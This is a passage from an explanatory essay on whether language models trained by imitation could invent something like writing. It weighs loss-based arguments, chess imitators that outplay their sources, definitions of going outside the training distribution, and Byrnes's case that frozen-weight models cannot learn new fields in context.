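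Gwern Branwen, another pseudonymous writer, sees the same last bit of loss as a reason for optimism. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, Branwen argues that a model first learns easy patterns, such as which letters are common and which words go together. It can then reduce the loss further only by getting hard cases right, such as keeping track of who in a story has died or predicting that ice cream in a freezer will stay frozen. These improvements are small because such cases make up little of the text, but they require the deepest understanding. Branwen concludes that training that keeps reducing the loss must eventually produce that understanding.

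Whether training teaches a model to invent depends on how much invention has in common with more ordinary tasks. Suppose a model loses track of which characters are dead in one document in a thousand, and this adds 3 nats to its loss each time. The average loss rises by 0.003 nats per document, more than 200 times the increase from missing every invention in the example above. Training will therefore do much more to correct this mistake than to teach the model to predict inventions. If invention uses the same abilities as everyday reasoning, the model gets them as a by-product of predicting everything else. But training on human text will hardly ever reward an ability that is useful for almost nothing except invention.

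The history of writing gives some support to Branwen's side. A scribe who used the sign for an arrow to write "life" was making a pun. Human text contains many puns, and many attempts to work out what somebody meant by an unfamiliar mark. The situation in Uruk was rare, because a clerk who could pun also had a stylus, a set of picture signs and a name to write down. A model that has learned the ordinary abilities might respond correctly in such a situation even though its training data contained no example of one. Low loss makes this more likely, but only a test in such a situation could confirm it.

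### Predicting people and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, such as 3,233, 53 and 61. The person who made the list chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads 3,233 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. For numbers a thousand digits long, nobody has a practical way to do this. Scientists report the result of an experiment after watching it happen, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. And a writer may spend days on a paragraph that a model has to predict one word at a time.

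Log loss continues to reward better prediction well beyond human ability, so this argument is a good answer to people who think that a system trained on human text must stop improving at that level. The argument also shows how strange a perfect imitator of text would be. To match the record's probabilities for what comes next after any text, it would have to factor enormous numbers, which no person can do. It would also have to write next year's scientific papers as well as next year's scientists, without doing their experiments.

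The argument is much less informative about real models, because rewarding a model for doing something doesn't make it possible. Newspapers print winning lottery numbers, and a model that could predict them would have a lower loss. But the best that models can do is learn to spread their probability evenly over the possible numbers. A model that has to predict two enormous primes can do much the same, and this will add very little to its loss, since few web pages list such primes. So we can't infer how far training will get from how hard perfect prediction would be.

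A second gap between prediction and invention is that a model might understand more than the people it predicts and still write only what they would have written. A very strong chess player who had to predict a beginner's next move would often have to predict a blunder. If asked to play exactly as the beginner would, the strong player would make that blunder. Someone who wants the strong player's best move has to ask for something other than faithful imitation.

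In the 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, disagreed. He said that if a network trained this way is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but he thought the network would have a good chance of working out how one would behave, because it has learned from so many people how insight and wisdom affect what a person does.

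The perfect-imitator argument doesn't apply to the imaginary sage, because it requires a real demonstrator for the imitator to match. Two models could make identical predictions about every real person and different ones about the sage. One might describe a deeper thinker, while the other might produce what people usually write when they want to sound wise, which is much more common in the data.

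People often write down an outcome before the steps that led to it, and this sometimes helps a user get better results from a model. If the model was trained on chess games that list the winner first, a user can start with "White wins" and let the model continue. It should then play White better than usual. But in games between weak players, White often wins because Black blunders. The model may have learned as much about Black's blunders as about good play by White, and a strong opponent won't make those blunders.

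Sutskever's suggestion therefore depends on how well models generalise, and he has since expressed doubts about that. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models did much better on tests than in actual use. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones he was discussing, but they have also had much more reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't clearly show what imitation alone can achieve.

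### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

Chess provides a cleaner test because playing strength is easy to measure. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next move in games people had played on the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500, the rating Lichess gives newcomers. The models never practised against an opponent and didn't search through possible continuations. In games against the chess program Stockfish, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third did not clearly surpass the players it had learned from.

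Those results depended on a setting called temperature, which changes how a program chooses among a model's predictions. At temperature $\tau$, the program picks move $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's own probability for the move. At a temperature of 1 this is just $p_i$, which gives plain imitation. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and close to zero the program always picks the likeliest one.

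Suppose that in some positions, every player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of two blunders, each 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these proportions also finds the good move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about 90% of the time, and close to zero, it always does. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among the players, which the good move wins as long as they make different mistakes. If they made the same blunder 60% of the time, a low temperature would make the model blunder every time. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' games were less varied, which may be why the third model gained so little.

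They also proved that the low temperature is essential. A perfect imitator of a group of players chooses each move as a player drawn at random from the group would. On any given set of positions, its expected score is an average of the players' expected scores, so it can't be higher than the best player's. A model that outscores all of them on those positions is therefore no longer imitating them faithfully.

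Lowering the temperature makes rare inventions even less likely. Suppose that an inventive move has a probability of one in a million and the usual move has a probability of one half. At a temperature of 0.1, the inventive move becomes about $10^{57}$ times less likely than the usual one. The formula uses only the probability of each move, so the setting that removes people's random mistakes also removes their rare brilliant ideas. A low temperature might do less harm to an invention like writing, and could even help if each step is the sensible thing to do once the earlier steps are in place.

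In 2025, Natalie Abreu, Zhang and others distinguished three ways an imitator can outperform the people or programs that supplied its data. They studied all three using simulated experts who answered questions about a made-up world, so the researchers knew exactly what each expert knew.

The chess models are an example of "skill denoising", in which a model cancels out the experts' separate mistakes. This isn't invention in any useful sense, since the model picks the move that its demonstrators already favoured, only more consistently than they did.

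In skill selection, each expert is good at something different, and the model learns to use the context to choose which expert to imitate. It could answer medical questions like a doctor and legal questions like a lawyer, and so do better overall than either. This breadth is a large part of what makes language models useful. But each of its good answers is one that some expert could already have given.

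In skill generalisation, the model answers a question that none of the experts could. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned from both can name the river that runs through the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues found that more varied data made this easier to learn.

Only skill generalisation could reasonably count as invention, and the case for it is stronger than the example suggests, because much human invention also combines things that different people already knew. Someone in Uruk, for instance, put picture signs next to numbers when both were already in use. But in the simulated world, the researchers chose the question, and its form indicated which two facts to connect. The scribe who first wrote "life" with an arrow had to notice that a sign for a thing could also stand for a sound,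 when nobody was asking whether it could.

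## What counts as outside the training distribution

A network's training distribution is the probability distribution its training examples came from. "Outside" the distribution has several meanings, and in some of them a language model goes outside it in almost every sentence it writes. These meanings matter because people who doubt that an imitator could invent things often say that a network works well on its training distribution but can't be trusted outside it, and that a real invention must lie outside it.

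### Unseen, unlikely and unfamiliar

In the weakest sense, an input or output is outside the training distribution if that exact input or output never occurred in training. If a good model has an average loss of 3 nats per word on a dull 20-word sentence, the sentence has a probability of $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$. Even a quadrillion sentences would almost certainly not include it. Most sentences of this length are new, so newness in this sense is not evidence that a writer is inventive.

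A probability close to zero isn't enough to put a text outside the distribution, since even the dull sentence has one. A better test compares a text's probability with that of ordinary text of the same length. If someone picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, each possible string has a probability of only $10^{-100}$, and no model can do better than that on the average string. This test is good at finding gibberish but isn't much use for finding inventions, because a great idea can be put in ordinary words. A tablet that used an arrow to mean "life" would have looked normal except for one sign.

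What counts as outside also depends on which distribution we mean. People always had a tiny probability of inventing writing, so it was inside the distribution of everything they might do, but it was outside the record of what they had done by 4000 BC.

New combinations of familiar things are another case. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes gives the example of a pink, fuzzy microphone that drops from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits. Nobody has seen this, but anyone can picture it immediately, which Byrnes says requires no learning. He explains some impressive feats of language models the same way. In his view, a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

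Some combinations are much harder than others, though. The microphone could just as well be blue and land among ducks, because the parts of the scene don't constrain one another. Another commenter imagined someone who learns metalworking one day and violin-making the next, and then builds a metal violin. This person already knows both crafts, but most ways of combining them would produce a terrible violin, because the metal has to withstand the pull of the strings and still sound good.

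Finally, the data may lack a concept altogether. Byrnes's example is linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. Someone who has never studied it can't follow a textbook sentence about eigenvectors, because the explanation of each unfamiliar term uses other unfamiliar terms. He thinks language models are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones. In his view, the data contain so many concepts that a model can do a great deal with those alone.

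It is hard to say where new combinations stop and new concepts start. Multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers takes only ordinary multiplication and addition:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot 5+2\cdot 6\\3\cdot 5+4\cdot 6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix}.$$

A ten-year-old could do this sum but would have no reason to choose it over countless other ways of combining the numbers. Someone with 1,000 ideas can form about half a million pairs, which is few enough to try, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten. So a "missing concept" may be a combination of known ideas that nobody could find by trying combinations at random.

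Jeffrey Heninger's *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024) argues that neural networks can only recombine what they have been given, while people can also add ideas that no recombination would produce. In linear algebra, the span of a set of arrows is every point you can reach by stretching them and joining them end to end. With two arrows that lie flat on a table, you can reach any point on the table but no point above it. Heninger predicts that an image model trained only on pictures without text won't invent writing, and that a model trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry won't invent hyperbolic geometry.

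Heninger also discusses a borderline case from chess. Programs advanced the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later learned the idea from them. The idea was new compared with known strategies, but Heninger counts it as a recombination of legal moves because a program can find such ideas by calculating very many sequences of moves. He doubts that anything could invent writing this way, because the set of all shapes one could draw is far too large to search.

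But the clerks of Uruk already had numerals, seal designs and a habit of putting a picture next to a number, so they could combine these much larger parts instead of searching all possible shapes. Heninger's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. A school for deaf children opened in 1977, and by 1986 its pupils had created a language with its own grammar, far too quickly to have searched all possible gestures. They also started with larger parts, since each child typically already had a few hundred signs for use with family and friends. Those signs help explain the vocabulary, but not how the children arrived at a grammar.

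### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the usual mathematical definition of interpolation and extrapolation can't support a common geometric argument that networks can't invent. The argument is that networks interpolate, filling in the gaps between training examples, while invention requires extrapolating beyond them.

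By that definition, a new example is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, which means that it is a weighted average of them. A new picture would qualify if you could make it by overlaying training pictures, as in a multiple exposure. Interpolation is common when each example is a single number, such as a height of 170 cm, which lies between 160 cm and 180 cm, but it almost never happens when each example consists of many numbers. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large, a new point will probably lie inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about $10^{13}$ points. For a small picture of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, the formula gives about $10^{115}$.

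Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a trained network to turn each photograph in ImageNet, a collection of over a million, into a list of 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of the numbers, 90% of new photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Networks that recognise photographs well therefore extrapolate almost all the time.

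*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that pictures vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions. This is true, but the definition still fails, because Balestriero and colleagues had also tested points along a single curve that wound through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still mostly fell outside the hull. Photographs of a clock show why. One taken at 3:05 comes between those taken at 3:00 and 3:10 in the obvious sense, but averaging those two produces a clock with two faint minute hands, not the photograph taken at 3:05.

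The convex-hull definition counts the ordinary photograph at 3:05 as an extrapolation and the ghostly clock with two minute hands as an interpolation. So we learn almost nothing about whether a network could invent writing from knowing that it is extrapolating in this sense. The everyday sense of "between" is more useful, but to apply it we have to decide which ways of varying an example are natural, and a great invention may change which ones we consider natural.

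### How far each step goes

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity is putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a pun or an analogy. Exploratory creativity is finding new things within an accepted set of rules, such as a new consequence of a physical theory. Transformational creativity is changing the rules to allow ideas that the old rules did not.

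The invention of writing involved all three of Boden's kinds of creativity. Putting a picture of a jar next to a numeral was a combination. Adding hundreds of signs for other goods and officials explored what that combination allowed. Using the sign for an arrow to write "life" was only a pun, but it changed the rules, because a system that had recorded goods and quantities could now, in principle, record any word. The third kind depends on what an idea makes possible, so the idea itself may be a small step from what people already do.

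How far a finished invention is from the data is a poor guide to how hard it was to invent. People may still arrive at a combination of ten ideas that nobody could find in one attempt if they can keep each step, as they did with writing. But the partial combinations have to be useful already, as accounting records with a few picture signs were.

A society also learns from each step it keeps. Children in Uruk who trained as scribes grew up with the signs their grandparents had invented, so the next step was always close to what they already knew. Training doesn't teach a network with fixed weights about its own inventions, because its training data stay the same however much it invents. Its tenth step might be close to its ninth but very far from anything in the data. Short steps can take such a network a long way only if it can learn enough from its earlier steps in the context window.

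### Situations an imitator creates for itself

An imitator that builds on its own earlier steps also builds on its own mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Their result, as given in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), concerns a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. An imitator acts for $H$ steps. In the situations that the demonstrator reaches, it chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, and each bad step costs at most 1. Leaving out constants, its total cost is at most

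$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

The square arises because the first mistake could happen at any of the $H$ steps and could spoil up to $H$ steps after it.

If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back on, it spends an average of half a step off the road on a journey of 100 steps. On a journey of 1,000 steps, the average is about 48. The journey is ten times as long, but the car spends nearly a hundred times as many steps off the road. If it could always get straight back on, the averages would be only 0.01 and 0.1 steps.

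Engineers can teach the car to recover with the demonstrator's help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) analyses an algorithm for this called DAgger. The learner drives, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and training continues with these answers added to the data, so those situations become part of the training distribution. Pretraining on text has no such step, because nobody asks the original writers how they would have continued after a model's mistake.

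*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists distribution shift among the problems that robots with learned behaviour must handle outside the laboratory. Broader experience seems to help, since *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that pretrained robot controllers coped better when conditions differed from those in training.

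For text, it makes more sense to compare whole distributions than to count wrong moves. Suppose that a model's expected loss is 0.001 nats per token higher than a perfect imitator's. The excess adds up to $0.001H$ nats over a text of $H$ tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$\text{total variation distance} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.001H}{2}}.$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the demonstrators give to any event, such as the text containing a correct proof. It runs from 0 to 1. The upper limit on this distance is 0.1 for a text of 20 tokens and about 0.32 for 200. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out. A sharper inequality gives a limit of 0.93 at that length, which is hardly more useful.

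But the model may still write well when the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one word in a hundred is a choice between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large". People choose each half the time, and the model chooses "large" 72% of the time but is otherwise perfect. Its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per word. Someone who counted the synonyms in a long text could often tell that the model had written it, but the text would be just as good. The same excess loss could also come from a rare mistake that ruins every long argument, and the inequality doesn't distinguish the two cases.

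Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that some of the pessimism about drift came from the way researchers had analysed training. The older analysis counted wrong moves one step at a time. Foster and colleagues instead studied training with log loss, which takes account of the probability of a whole sequence of moves. Their central idea is simple when the demonstrator never acts at random. Until the first point where the imitator and the demonstrator would disagree, both pass through the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere on a journey is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so training on the demonstrator's journeys can bring it down for the imitator's journeys too. The resulting limit is

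$$\text{lost performance} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole journey can be worth, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 1%, the imitator loses at most about 1.5% of $R$, however long the journey is. For a journey of 1,000 steps, the older analysis gives about 1.8 times $R$ (again leaving out constants), which is more than there is to lose.

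In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators didn't fall further short as the task got longer. Small experiments with text gave broadly similar results.

However, this limit assumes that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. And if every step matters and the demonstrator acts partly at random, as people writing text seem to, the number of demonstrations required can still grow with the square of the length.

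Even the squared Hellinger distance version of the theorem, which allows for random demonstrators, guarantees nothing about an actual large language model if we count every possible setting of its weights as a candidate. If each of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 16 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 4.5 trillion. With 15 billion training texts (a round number), the limit on the squared Hellinger distance is about 600, but that distance can never exceed 2. Yet models of this size write coherent text thousands of words long. The theory is too weak to predict whether a trained network will stay close to its demonstrators, so we can't use it to determine whether such a network could invent something.

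An imitator can also go wrong by treating its own output as evidence, like the imitation clerk that wrote "33" and concluded that the storeroom held 33 jars. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that this problem disappears if the imitator can see everything the expert knew.

The problem matters for invention because inventors have to guess. When people write a confident sentence, they have often checked what it says. If a model writes the same sentence as a guess and then reads it back as it would read a person's, it may treat the guess as established and build on it. The risk is greater for a new theory about the world than for a proof, because most of what a reader needs to check a proof is on the page, while the observations that would justify the theory may never have been in the text.

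### Testing for combination and transformation

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses Boden's types to sort mathematics problems. The researchers wrote 40 problem generators, covering areas from arithmetic to geometry and logic puzzles, so that they could control exactly what a model was trained and tested on. The "exploratory" test uses harder problems of a familiar kind. For example, a model might be trained to count the rectangles inside an octagon and then tested on a twelve-sided figure. The "compositional" test requires the model to combine two skills it was trained on separately. In the "transformative" test, the familiar method fails or is far too slow.

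For example, a model is trained to count the five-letter words it can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s by going through the cases one at a time. Then it has to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from $n-1$ copies each of three different letters. Going through the cases would be very tedious, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited copies there would be $3^n$ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, so the answer is $3^n-3$, or 240 for five-letter words.

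Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems for each test. Its score on logic puzzles started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on puzzles like those it had practised and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Practice on separate skills also worked well, but scores on most problems that combined two of them rose by only about 6 points, and scores on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials didn't rise at all. On transformative problems, the score after training was often 0%. In one case, training on the usual kind of problem about the rank of a matrix lowered the model's score on the unusual kind from 70% to about 40%.

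These results fit the idea that new combinations are more difficult than harder versions of the same problem, and new methods more difficult still. But the test is less transformative than its name suggests, because the model's pretraining text almost certainly included the trick of counting everything and subtracting the exceptions. A problem that needs this trick is outside the distribution of the 1,000 practice problems, but probably not outside that of pretraining. The model failed to switch to a method it had probably seen, which is easier than inventing one.

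The extra practice was also reinforcement learning, so the failures aren't specific to imitation. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got harder. On one kind of counting problem, dozens of attempts at the hardest level produced no correct answers. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. The comparison between the three kinds of problem is more likely to remain useful, though it may not hold for much larger models.

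Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested imitation more directly by asking whether training a model to predict the next token teaches it to produce new examples of a pattern or mainly to repeat the examples it has seen. They used very simple artificial tasks so that they could check every output for originality.

One task resembles writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, although it comes last, and then find two words that lead to it. In the artificial version, the model is trained on triples of two children followed by their parent, all with made-up names. It then has to produce new, correct triples. The score is the proportion of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

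The natural method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, a model needs to learn only 5,000 links between parent and child. But in next-token training, the model is always given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up which parent they share. Once it has learned this shortcut, nothing in training encourages it to choose the parent first. It then has to learn which of about 250,000 pairs of children can appear together.

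The experiments supported this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with training in which a model of two billion weights also had to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones. The second method raised the score nearly fivefold on this task and on a similar one, finding triangles in a network of links. Models trained the ordinary way mostly failed because they repeated their training data. The advantage was smaller or absent in a much smaller model of the same type, and the researchers expect the advantage to shrink with more training data.

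A perfect imitator would do very well at this task. The training examples are correct triples picked at random, so an exact copy of the process that picks them would also produce correct triples, and most would be new if the training set contained only a small share of the possible ones. The low scores therefore show that next-token training on limited data is weak even at a kind of novelty that lies entirely within the training distribution. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately left out transformational creativity, so their results give no direct evidence about it.

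They also got more variety by putting a string of random characters in front of each training example and giving the model a new random string each time it wrote. The model then produced varied and original triples even when it always chose the most likely next token, which would normally make it write the same thing every time. They don't fully understand why this works. One possibility is that the random string lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of averaging over many at every word. If that is right, a model could vary its ideas without also making random mistakes in carrying them out.

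The order of the words also matters. If the parent came first, each word would follow from the earlier ones by a simple rule, and the model wouldn't need a hidden plan. A model that writes notes before its answer can put the parent first in its notes. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, and they doubt it would be efficient for harder problems, where a model might have to write out a huge number of candidates before finding a good one.

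## Whether an imitator can copy learning itself

Most large inventions take months or years, and the later steps depend on things the inventor learned earlier. A perfect imitator would match the results of that learning too. A language model with fixed weights has to do all of that learning in its context window. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that learning this way can't work for anything as large as a new field of science, and that training by imitation can't fix the problem.

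### A network that watches another network learn

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean more than keeping track of new facts. His standard examples are programs that learn a game from scratch and a human brain over a lifetime. Both start out knowing almost nothing, become experts, and discover things that nobody around them has demonstrated. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

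His main thought experiment uses the deep Q network, a program that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games. In one of them, Breakout, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network looks at the screen $s$ and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the score it can expect from then on if it makes move $a$. After the move it receives a reward $r$ and sees a new screen $s'$. The program then adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to

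$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count slightly less. Suppose the network expected 5 points, hit a brick worth 1 point, and now expects 6 from its best next move. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94, so the program raises the estimate. This is called temporal-difference learning. Each correction uses estimates that earlier corrections produced, so the whole process is a very long chain. A later version of the network learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, although nobody had shown it this trick.

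Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the deep Q network's moves while the network improves from random play over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by following its own predictions. Byrnes thinks it is easy to copy the skill a learner has already reached. But over the next ten million moves, the network would keep improving until it played far better than anything the transformer had seen. He says the transformer would not do the same, even if all ten million moves fitted into its context window.

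Byrnes's reason is that two learning algorithms are involved. Imitation training changes the transformer's weights, and temporal-difference learning changes the deep Q network's weights. Once imitation training ends, the transformer's weights are frozen, so it has to reproduce the effects of temporal-difference learning with its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice for millions of updates, because the only practical way to find out where they lead is to carry them out. He says a system that did so would be running temporal-difference learning and would no longer be doing imitation learning.

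This assumes that there is no shortcut. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can carry out a few steps of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, while its own weights stay fixed. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. One way is to fit the rule $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. A single step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i$, so the prediction is

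$$wx=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A simple attention layer can compute the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Each additional layer can carry out another step. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $w$ is 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Each layer halves the distance between $w$ and its correct value, 2, so after ten layers $w$ is 1.998.

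Byrnes accepts that this result shows a model can imitate a small number of weight updates in its context window. One commenter on his post put the limit at roughly one update per layer, however long the context is. But in the example, $w$ is $2(1-2^{-k})$ after $k$ steps, so anyone who sees the pattern can calculate the millionth step without working through the earlier ones.

Nobody knows a formula like that for a deep Q network learning Breakout, and there probably isn't one. But an imitator would only have to improve about as fast as the network, not reproduce every step, and Byrnes has no proof that it couldn't do so by a method that takes less computation. Another commenter, who had tried to find out how imitators of this kind work internally, complained that Byrnes's confidence rested on a guess about what a transformer can represent, and that such guesses are easy to get wrong.

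### Diaries and one-hour jobs

Byrnes makes the same point about people in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He imagines a thousand people who each spend a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and keep diaries. A model trained on the diaries would learn category theory, along with beginners' usual misunderstandings. It could imitate a learner called Joe as he is today, or as he will be after the month. But it wouldn't learn how Joe gets from one state to the other, at least not well enough to invent a new field.

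The way log loss works gives some support to this. Predicting what someone writes on day 20 mostly requires knowing category theory and what people tend to get wrong in the third week. After a few hundred diaries, a model might know both, and a general grasp of how people come to understand things would improve its predictions only a little. If every diary were about a different subject, general habits of learning would be the main thing the diaries had in common, and the example would be much less convincing. Even then, ordinary training text covers most subjects many times over, and a model that already knows a subject doesn't have to learn it alongside the diarist.

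Levoso suggested that clever adults who couldn't remember anything for more than an hour might still invent all sorts of things if they took notes obsessively. Byrnes's answer is "obviously not". He imagines hiring capable adults from a century before linear algebra to invent the subject, dismissing each of them after an hour but letting them leave notes for one another. He thinks they would fail however many people took part, because each would need much more than an hour to become familiar with the ideas in the notes and so would never get far enough to add a new one.

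The example seems right if each worker stays for only an hour. But if workers could stay for forty years, it would be much like the history of mathematics, in which everyone eventually leaves and their successors have to learn from what they wrote and taught. So the example shows that each worker needs enough time to reach the frontier, but not how much time a language model would need. A person reads perhaps 15,000 words in an hour, while a model can take in hundreds of thousands in far less time. Byrnes would say that taking in words is not the same as understanding them, and most of the disagreement is about this point.

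### Can notes replace new weights?

In Byrnes's best-known example, developers remove linear algebra, and everything that grew out of it, from a model's training text. Someone then puts a linear algebra textbook, or a whole shelf of them, into the model's context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer them or develop the subject further. He thinks it would do no better with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century.

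A person who had never seen linear algebra would also be lost on the first day. But over several weeks her brain would change, and she would begin to understand sentences that had meant nothing to her. If she could send her notes back in time to herself on the first day, they would help her about as much as another textbook. On Byrnes's account, a model with frozen weights stays where she was on the first day, because its weights can't change as her brain did.

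Several commenters objected that a model can write notes and reason in them at length. Whether this helps depends on how information moves through a transformer. The network is a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 405B has 126), and each layer works on the results of the layer below, for the current token and all earlier ones. Information only moves up the stack, so what layer 7 computes at the 12th token can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. In a single pass through its layers, Llama therefore can't reach a conclusion that takes more than 126 steps if each step depends on the one before.

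The model can get around that limit by writing, because each token it writes is fed back into its first layer. With 10,000 tokens of written reasoning, it can run up to 1.26 million layers in sequence. Suppose a text contains thousands of sentences like "the key to box 17 is in box 402", and the model has to follow the trail through 1,000 boxes. If it writes down each box as it goes, each step is an easy look-up.

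Byrnes replies that this works only when the notes are easy to understand. A model can see immediately what "box 402" refers to, but its notes on linear algebra would be full of linear algebra, and it would read them "with fresh eyes" on every pass, using the same number of layers. For this purpose, he says, the notes are just more pages of the textbook. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, its own notes couldn't either, so it couldn't choose a useful next word.

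The argument is valid, but it depends on how many layers a new concept takes. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column of two 1s is an eigenvector of this matrix, because multiplying it by the matrix makes it three times as long without changing its direction. To follow that, you need to know how to multiply a column by a matrix and what it means to stretch a column. A first course might have 20 levels of definitions that build on one another like this. If a model needs three layers to get a working grasp of each level, the course takes 60 layers, which fits into Llama's 126. If it needs 30, it runs out of layers after four levels. Nobody seems to know which number is closer. Byrnes could also say that mathematicians have a feel for how these ideas fit together, which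 goes well beyond unpacking definitions.

The commenter who argued with him longest thought that notes could make later passes easier. After a model reads a good explanation of matrices, the stored results at the end of the explanation may contain a compact representation of the idea. Even the early layers could then look this up instead of working it out again, so the stored results would work much like changed weights. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when the first doesn't help. The commenter admitted that current models were bad at this and that pretraining might never produce the ability.

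However, a model has to put everything it has worked out into words before its early layers can use it. This is a bottleneck, even though the model can write as many tokens as it needs. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token it writes carries at most 17 bits from the last layer back to the first, while each layer passes 16,384 numbers up to the next.

The comparison between context and weights can be made exact, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show. In simplified form, suppose that a layer with weights $W$ receives the input $a$ when there is no context and $a+\Delta a$ when there is. Its output with the context is the same as it would have been without the context if its weights had been

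$$W+\frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}.$$

If $W$ is 2 and the context raises the input from 3 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 8, as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to 2⅔. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning must by definition involve new weights. But the formula holds regardless of how much the model has understood. The equivalent change in the weights differs for every input, and it disappears when the context is removed.

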